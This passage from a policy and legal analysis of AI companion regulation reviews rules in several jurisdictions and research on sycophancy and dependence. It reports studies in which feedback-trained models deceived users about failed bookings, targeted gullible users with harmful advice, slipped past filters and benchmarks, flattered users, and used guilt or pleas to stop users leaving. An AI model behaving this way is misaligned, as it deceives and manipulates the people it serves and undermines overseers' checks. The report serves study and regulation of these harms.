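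Two other proposals address what happens after a violation or after harm is discovered. The US House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026) would treat violations as breaches of an FTC rule, so the FTC could seek civil penalties for a first offence. It usually cannot do that under the general ban on unfair practices. At a Brookings event (2026), Gaia Bernstein presented *From Bans to Recalls*, a public health framework for companion chatbots. Recalls suit harm that appears only after months of use, although withdrawing a companion could distress people who depend on it.

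### Objections from industry and its allies

ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) warns that states may over-regulate AI companions, or even ban minors from using them, before the technology can reach its full potential. The twelve state laws also differ in whom they cover, what they prohibit and how companies must establish age. A large provider can apply the strictest version everywhere, but a small one may find it expensive even to work out which version is strictest. These differences are a good argument for a federal standard, but a weaker argument against states acting before Congress does, because Congress has done little so far.

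ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published in August 2026, objects to time limits, bans for all minors, the "addiction" narrative and treating sycophancy as a scapegoat. The last objection is hard to accept, since OpenAI itself withdrew a product update for being sycophantic. ITIF considers warning labels and disclosures mostly ineffective, though it supports teaching children that AI systems have no emotions. If it is right about disclosures, the disclosure duty in all twelve state laws does very little, and that could just as easily justify stricter rules on behaviour.

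The concern about lost benefits is more serious. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argues that students from poorer families, who use AI instead of a private tutor, would suffer most if companies withdrew their tools. The law does not require companies to withdraw AI tutors, and a chatbot can explain algebra without claiming to have feelings. But the law's exception covers only tools that cannot discuss anything else, so a general assistant would not qualify. A company might well decide that blocking children is cheaper than preventing its assistant from praising a pupil too warmly. The law therefore needs a definition of "flattery" that allows encouragement.

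Age checks affect adults too. ITIF opposes them for all users and suggests letting parents set a "trustworthy child flag" on a device, which apps would then recognise. That would protect privacy better, but it would miss children whose parents never set the flag. The New York business council says the state's law contradicts itself by referring to "actual knowledge" of age while requiring every user to prove their age. The two provisions are compatible if the first covers what the company knows and the second makes it find out users' ages, but the drafting is clumsy.

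Criticism of age checks also comes from outside industry. Agustín Reyna, director of the consumer group BEUC, told the New York Times that age verification is "not a silver bullet" and raises privacy concerns. CCIA Europe, a technology lobbying group, warned that collecting data for age checks would attract cybercriminals. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites, but its reasoning concerned material that states may lawfully keep from children, which most chatbot conversations do not contain.

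Supporters respond mainly by pointing to harm to children. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the state Assembly, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from a children's advocacy group, compares chatbots to a charger that starts a fire. The comparison suits unplanned dependence, since product law has never required a manufacturer to have intended the fire. But it accounts less well for benefits, because the qualities that make people depend on a chatbot can be the ones they value, unlike the defect that makes a charger catch fire.

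### Adults, and the rules in Britain and China

Nearly all the duties that deal with dependence protect only minors. An adult in Washington or Oregon gets disclosures and crisis referrals, and the KIDS Act would give adults nothing once a provider has established their age. One reason is that adults have a stronger claim to choose their own company, and another is that legislators agree more easily about children. But adults can also become dependent, which is why Fairplay's model bill would protect all users. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional and relational harms correlated with chatbots in both adults and minors, and noted that the scientific evidence on minors was limited.

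Britain's plans are narrower still. Lexis+, a legal information service, says the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other, so standalone chatbots fall into a grey area. In mid-2026 the government announced that chatbots should keep children away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said "wider measures" would follow, according to the law firm CMS. Critics object that the plan misses general companion apps that foster emotional dependency. The words "specifically designed" would also exclude most behaviour that emerged from training.

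In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures that would protect adults as well as children. They cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would prohibit providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. On its own, that prohibition would depend on the provider's purpose, so the unaware provider in version A would not violate it.

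The draft would also require providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when someone shows signs of addiction. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours and could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. These duties would apply whatever the provider intended, so a company that never checked for dependence would be in breach even if it had not wanted users to become dependent. But the protection would reduce users' privacy, because a provider can assess how dependent someone has become only by analysing their most personal conversations.

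## Training experiments: manipulative behaviour that nobody asked for

A company accused of manipulation may reply that it never asked its assistant to manipulate anyone. Training experiments can test whether that reply is plausible. Researchers reward a model for winning approval or engagement, leave manipulation out of the instructions, and compare its behaviour before and after training.

### Rewarding a thumbs-up

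In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot model that had already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the approved replies and away from the disapproved ones. They repeated the process with each new version until the ratings levelled off.

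| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who takes the risk and enjoys it | To leave out the negative consequences |
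| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model behaved well in almost all conversations except some of the risky-choice ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and the researchers also produced it in larger models from Google.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded it. Background notes described this minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. The model learned to encourage the minority's harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. The result held even when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

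In the invented example of 1,000 users, a phrase likewise affected only the 50 lonely ones. But Williams and colleagues built the susceptible group, and the signs that identified it, into their simulation. They showed that training can teach a model to find and exploit such a group if it exists, but they didn't show how many real people belong to one.

Two obvious fixes did not work well. Adding conventional safety examples improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather, which the filter often did not flag as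 harmful.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem too, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model. A language model could spot open encouragement of drug use when it reviewed conversations like those used in training. Outsiders don't know what those conversations were, so only the developer can run that check, and a regulator would have to ask for the conversations.

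The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning may therefore be weak evidence of intent in a legal case.

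### Targeting a few people or flattering everyone

Whether a model targets susceptible users depends on what it can see about them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to improve the mood of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model could not see which users wanted this. The researchers trained versions with the share of these users ranging from zero to half, then tested each version on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were to blame for a conflict. Other Reddit users had judged half of these people to be at fault.

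The more validation-seekers there were in training, the more readily the model told everyone they were not to blame. For every additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers, it sided with at-fault authors 3 to 4 percentage points more often. The original model sided with them 34% of the time, and versions trained without validation-seekers stayed at about that level. Versions trained with validation-seekers distinguished at-fault authors from innocent ones as well as the original did, but sided with both more often.

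Asking for honesty made little difference. In versions trained with validation-seekers as a quarter or half of users, agreement with users who were at fault rose by 13 points when they made no request and by 11 points when they asked the model to say if they were wrong. When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, however, the model did target validation-seekers. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else.

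Real assistants fall somewhere in between. They aren't given a label saying that a user is lonely, but people often mention it, and some assistants remember earlier conversations. If training makes an assistant clingier with everyone, not only with people who mention being alone, an EU consumer authority can use the average consumer as its benchmark and doesn't have to show that lonely users are a vulnerable group. In the United States, the result on honesty requests weakens the argument that users can avoid flattery by asking for frank answers.

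The versions trained without validation-seekers show that the change came from the mix of users, not from the reward alone. A provider that regularly retrains on users' reactions could therefore end up with a more flattering assistant without changing its method, just because more people started seeking reassurance from it.

Zhang and colleagues also examined six publicly released models that developers had trained for empathy. Five were more likely than their base models to side with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Each model differed from its base model in several ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

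### How much does approval training explain?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's score from the reward model, which predicts people's ratings, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

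Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and that agreement scores one point more than correction. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so the trained model agrees 54% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time. This can happen without anyone intending it, because raters only need to like agreement slightly more. If they like correction more, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

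The researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the score when a reply endorses a false belief. It requires a reliable way to detect endorsement, which is hard when the endorsement is only implied, and they have not tested their version in full training. Still, a provider that knows about the problem can't easily claim it had nothing to try.

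In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that approval training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Before the models learned from people's preferences, they learned from example conversations that developers had collected or generated. By the end of that stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

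Approval may still be an indirect cause, because more advanced models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations. Yang and colleagues also studied training on fixed sets of preferences, not on live clicks or return visits. But their results are a good reason not to assume that every sycophantic assistant learned this behaviour from its users.

The source of the habit matters less under the AI Act than one might expect, because the European Commission's guidelines cover manipulation that a system learns from training data or by gaming human feedback. But the source does affect the evidence. If the habit came from example conversations, the optimisation target is weak evidence of whether the system had the objective of changing what users do, but the provider can't blame users' preferences for examples that its own staff selected.

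A provider can also make a model sycophantic while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to sound warmer had error rates about 8 percentage points higher, and 11 points higher when the user had stated a belief. Sycophancy is widespread. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and argues that developers have little incentive to stop sycophancy because it drives engagement.

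### Winning over customers, voters and real users

Optimising for commercial success can have similar side effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful behaviour, such as misrepresentation or disinformation, increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

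Some of the large relative increases are small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose by 57%, from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches. The exception was the other model's social media posts, in which disinformation fell. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. Persuasiveness learned on simulated people can therefore carry over to real ones, but this check did not measure whether anyone was misled or harmed.

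The experiment at Meta, in which an assistant trained to earn heart reactions began saying "bye" too often, used reactions from real users. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. A regulator could cite this as a commercial reason for choosing the target. But both versions trained on hearts asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the original, whereas one would expect more questions from an assistant that had learned to keep people talking. A company's choice of target is thus poor evidence of what its assistant learned, unless someone also examines the assistant.

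### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data.

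OpenAI says that, besides the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the assistant's memory of users made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The company had not asked for this behaviour, since its published guidelines for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update before release looked good. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the new version. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

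By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

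OpenAI's account is good evidence that training on approval can change a deployed assistant in ways its maker does not want and does not catch in testing. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause than a controlled experiment would be, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI named emotional over-reliance as one of the risks but did not measure dependence.

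OpenAI reduced the problem overnight and removed the update within days. That speed matters for version B, in which the provider has seen that its assistant acts hurt when users say goodbye and does nothing. A provider that leaves a known pattern in place for months can't easily claim that it was technically difficult to fix, unless its older versions behaved the same way.

### Incentives without a human manipulator

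These cases are hard to describe if manipulation always requires a person who intends it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss four features that a definition could use instead:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions affect some objective.
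- **Covertness:** people don't know how the system is trying to influence them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

A researcher can look for an incentive by tracing how the reward depends on the user. If a company rewards an assistant in training for return visits, the assistant's replies affect how the user feels about leaving, and those feelings affect whether the user comes back. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the user's feelings, but it may not learn to do so if training is too short or the model is too weak.

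Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. A model that tries random replies might make a user feel guilty once by chance. Chance is a poor explanation if the model does so whenever people try to leave, and changes its approach when the old one stops working. Carroll and colleagues do not take intent to imply that a system is conscious or morally responsible, and they insist that designers remain responsible for safety. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure this kind of intent.

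Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, apply these ideas to the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" and use the system's intent to exclude incidental manipulation. This is a workable way to interpret the Commission's exception for incidental behaviour. The model that gave bad advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded it would not qualify for that exception, even though nobody asked it to target them. Franklin and colleagues are more cautious about covertness, because people often notice a guilt trip and still give in to it.

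### What a regulator can infer from these experiments

Training experiments are most useful for the first part of a case under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. They show that training a system on a target such as approval can produce manipulative techniques even when nobody asks for them, which makes it more plausible that a system's "objective" includes changing what users do. To apply this to a particular assistant, a regulator also needs the provider's records of what it optimised for and examples of the assistant's responses.

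The strongest evidence would come from repeating the experiment on the provider's own model. A regulator could ask for the versions from before and after training on return visits, and have the same simulated users say goodnight to both. Some of these users would mention being alone. If only the later version replied as if hurt, and only to those users, the provider would struggle to call the behaviour incidental.

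None of this would prove harm, because simulated users have no sleep or friends to lose and may not react as people do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were unusually polite, and that asking them to say "please" and "thank you" less often moved 11 of 18 test tasks to a different level of difficulty. Those tasks did not involve companionship, but imitating a lonely person over several months is hardly easier. Researchers still have an ethical reason to use simulations, because they should not train a chatbot to manipulate vulnerable people just to see whether it hurts them.

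The experiments also affect what a provider should foresee. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy a "predictable failure mode" of training on ratings that reward affirmation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that the law could infer an AI system's intention from its foreseeable effects, or look only at whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. One could even argue that once researchers have published a risk, no provider can call the resulting behaviour incidental.

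A provider would reply that foreseeing a type of risk is different from foreseeing it in one product. The evidence partly supports this. Meta's assistant learned to end conversations early, and preference training did not increase sycophancy in five of the nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues. Someone who had read all of this research could not predict that the next version of a particular assistant would tell lonely people it missed them.

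But a behaviour can be foreseeable and still be incidental. Whether it is incidental depends on how it relates to the training, which a publication can't change. Foreseeability matters when a regulator asks whether the provider took suitable precautions. If a type of risk is known, the provider has reason enough to test for it, even if it can't predict the result.

The standard for such tests has also risen. At the start of 2024, a provider could reasonably have trusted a good score on a sycophancy benchmark. Since then, Williams and colleagues have shown that these benchmarks can miss a model that targets a few susceptible users, and Zhang and colleagues have shown that they can miss one that has become more lenient with everyone. A provider that trains on approval in late 2026 and relies on benchmarks alone is ignoring published evidence that they are not enough.

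## Trials with people: does the system's behaviour cause dependence?

Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, so a survey that finds more loneliness among heavy users can't establish which came first. Following the same people over time helps only partly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But a failing marriage might lead someone to withdraw from friends, talk more to a companion and feel worse, without the companion causing any of it.

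In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different versions of a chatbot at random. If the sample is large enough, the groups start out about equally lonely and are about equally likely to lose a job or a partner during the trial, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. Comparing users with non-users measures the effect of chatbots in general. But a regulator usually needs to know the effect of one behaviour, such as acting hurt when a user says goodnight, and the best way to measure that is to compare the same system with and without the behaviour.

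### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants, who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

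The paper reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version reported that voice chatbots initially appeared to reduce loneliness, so it matters which version a lawyer or regulator cites.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. This is not an experimental result, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked. The people who talked longest may already have been the most dependent. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show how they would have done without it. The researchers varied voice and topic, not clinginess or flattery, so the null results don't show whether those two behaviours, which concern a regulator, cause dependence.

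Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, looked again at the same 981 people. Over the month, participants' preferences for talking about personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when their conversations had turned personal. In new experiments, 944 people described an emotional experience in a five-minute text chat with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

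The experiments suggest how a habit of confiding in an AI could begin without the user planning it. But a changed preference is not in itself dependence, since a good dentist also changes people's preferences.

### Warmer and colder versions of one model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that best isolates a system's behaviour. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern of changes to those numbers, called a steering vector, that made replies more relationship-seeking when added and less so when subtracted. They varied how much they added or subtracted to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed emotions and experiences of its own, and behaved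 as if it cared about the relationship. The least relationship-seeking version was formal and impersonal.

For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate sample of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

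On 100-point scales, people who talked to relationship-seeking versions of the AI reported about 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended than people who talked to relationship-avoiding ones. They felt about 10 points better understood and relied on the AI about 3 points more. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was about 6 points higher, an effect that did not appear after a single session.

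The warm versions' advantage in enjoyment, by contrast, shrank over time. In the first conversation people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Addiction research distinguishes "liking" something from "wanting" it, because people sometimes crave what they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person fell into this group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The classification is based on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, so someone can be in the group without finding it hard to stop using the AI.

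A behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end, participants could give up extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. On average, the warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Using a warm version of the AI for four weeks had no detectable effect on mental or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). People assigned emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people assigned political ones. That may only mean that arguing about policy did people some good, since those who discussed their feelings ended up no worse than the single-session sample.

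The trial also helps explain how a company could produce attachment without seeking it. Warmth has its greatest advantage in the first conversation, roughly when developers collect ratings. Attachment peaked at half the maximum warmth, and the median model released in 2025 was already at just over a quarter of the maximum.

### A more agreeable assistant

Researchers can vary flattery more easily than warmth, because they can do it with written instructions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed users' views, stayed neutral or challenged them. In the longest of their five studies, they assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these versions or to no AI. The AI groups discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions over three weeks.

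By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a 7-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 points compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. For satisfaction, that would put the average person in the sycophantic group at roughly the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent with others, in how well people felt understood by others, or in intellectual humility.

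These effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social networks. That helps a regulator who must judge a practice by the average consumer, though a sample meant to represent the general population contains few people in crisis.

In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three versions briefly, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best, not because its advice was better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* similarly reports that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict and more likely to say they would use the model again.

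### Two weeks without AI

A trial that takes AI away can test existing habits, which a trial that introduces people to a new chatbot can't do. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, randomly assigning them to a block of either two weeks or one day.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 people who still responded. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some participants described going to friends or colleagues with questions they would normally have asked an AI. There was no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

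Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and information, so an assistant may reduce human contact even if it doesn't pretend to be a friend. But this result is of limited use to a regulator applying the manipulation rules. Answering questions well enough that people don't need to ask a colleague is not a manipulative technique, and the trial varied access to AI as a whole rather than any particular behaviour.

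### Staying after saying goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested the behaviour closest to the hurt goodnight. They first audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's final reply was emotionally manipulative.

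In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast between Flourish and the others as evidence that a company's design goals influence how its app behaves. That is plausible, but the cause can't be identified from the replies alone. A developer may have written an instruction, the model may have learned the habit in training, or a user may have created a possessive character for others to talk to.

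The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and send a goodbye message. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
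| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, repeated the result for the hint, which worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. The tactic can therefore work without an attachment.

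The people who stayed did not seem to want to. In 250 of the continued conversations, three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and many were simply being polite. In the second experiment, people who received the hint were more curious than the control group but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than it did. In version C, a provider keeps hurt goodbyes because retention has risen, and it might argue that users stayed because they liked the warmer assistant. It could test that defence by taking similar measurements of its own users.

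Guilt did not explain the extra time either, even after the plea. The researchers had partly expected this, since guilt usually needs an established relationship and participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Whether guilt keeps people talking after a year with a companion chatbot is still unknown.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges. The plea raised readers' intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The hint had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that chose its model by how well it retained users might therefore drop the plea and keep the hint, without anyone there deciding that the hint was fair.

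### Relief from loneliness

Trials have also found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, both after single sessions and over a week. It worked better than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing relative to students without one.

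People may still do better than chatbots over longer periods. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a trial in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness over time, while daily chats with a supportive chatbot did not. The comparison somewhat favoured the human pairs, because they had met briefly beforehand.

Warmth can also have practical benefits. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared empathetic and plain versions of an exercise coach. Step counts and trust tended to be higher with the empathetic version, though its users may have felt slightly less relief from stress.

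These findings are compatible with the drop in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks, because the trials compare AI with different alternatives. A companion can improve an evening that someone would have spent alone, but months of asking an assistant instead of a colleague leave the same person with fewer conversations. A provider that cites the benefit and a regulator that cites the lost conversations may therefore both be right.

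### What a dependence score measures

Questionnaires on problematic chatbot use often borrow from scales for gambling, gaming and social media. Many of those scales follow the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of addiction:

- salience (the activity dominates a person's thinking)
- mood modification
- tolerance (needing more of it)
- withdrawal
- conflict with other people or activities
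- relapse after trying to stop.

Conflict and relapse are close to the definition of emotional dependence used here, which requires damage to other parts of life and difficulty cutting back. Salience and mood modification also occur with harmless hobbies such as gardening. A total score adds the components together, so two people can have the same score when only one of them is neglecting their children. A trial can also find a higher average score in one group even if no one in it has reached a harmful level.

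Kirk and colleagues avoided a single addiction score and measured attachment mainly by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Someone might agree after any pleasant month of paid conversations, and the ratings rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. That looks more like sadness at the end of a pleasant experience than withdrawal, although the difference between the warm and cold versions still needs explaining.

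People's own judgments do not settle whether they are dependent on AI. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' sense of being dependent did not align well with existing measures of AI dependence. These questionnaires may miss something users notice, or users may call themselves dependent on a tool they merely find convenient.

The trials give good reason to measure dependence and harm separately. Warm models increased attachment without a detectable change in health. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away, loneliness changed, but problematic use did not differ significantly between the groups at follow-up. A high score for either dependence or harm is therefore poor evidence of the other, and a regulator who needs to prove significant harm should look directly for lost sleep, money or friendships.

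### Distortion is easier to support than harm

The goodbye experiments are fairly good evidence of distortion. People said they were leaving, a message changed what they did next, and they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who received a neutral farewell. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a system need only be capable of materially distorting behaviour, which an experiment can test directly.

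It is harder to say whether the distortion is material. The plea added 26 seconds and the hint added 82. Multiplying these figures by 365 nights would be wrong, because the effect could shrink as people learn to ignore the message, much as they tired of the warm model, or grow as they become attached. None of these experiments measured real cancellations or purchases, which leaves a further gap in the evidence for consumer law. In its defence, a provider could even cite the finding that pleading makes people want to leave the app.

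The comparison of warm and cold models is the best evidence under a rule against behaviour "likely to create emotional dependencies", such as the one in the proposed KIDS Act. If one extra person in 23 shows early signs of dependence, a provider will reply that the other 22 do not, and that early signs are not dependence. The outcome of the case would then depend on whether "likely" refers to the typical user or to some users.

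The evidence for significant harm is much weaker. The trials found small changes in loneliness and social satisfaction, and mostly none in mental health. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users. This argument might help the US Federal Trade Commission, which accepts small harms to many people as substantial injury but does not ordinarily count emotional impact. It is doubtful that a slight dip in satisfaction counts as significant harm under the AI Act just because many people share it.

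### Why trials miss severe and slow harm

Finding no effect on the average user is weak evidence against rare, severe harm. If 1% of users got worse by one standard deviation, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for any of these trials to detect.

Exposure was also light. In the trial of warm and cold models, the daily conversations totalled at most about three and a half hours over the month, which a heavy user of a companion app might exceed in a day. The researchers monitored participants' welfare and gave them a button to end a conversation and report harm. These safeguards are appropriate, but they mean that a careful researcher would step in before severe harm developed, whereas a commercial app might not.

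A trial that instructs people to talk to a chatbot every day can't show whether they would find it hard to stop, which is the core of dependence. The two-week block came closer to testing this, but it included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who couldn't bear to would have stayed out.

Providers will add that the models are out of date, since the main trials used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, all of which have successors. This somewhat weakens the exact figures, because a newer model may be warmer or better at letting people leave. It weakens the general finding less, because politeness and curiosity have not changed. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a 10-point scale. The provider is best placed to settle the matter by repeating the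 comparison on its current model.

The largest gap in these trials is that they recruited adults, while the newest laws mostly protect children. Ethics committees normally allow only low-risk research on children unless it may benefit them, so researchers should not give lonely 12-year-olds a clingier chatbot to test whether they become dependent on it. Results from adults can't simply be applied to children, who may form attachments faster and understand less about what a chatbot is.

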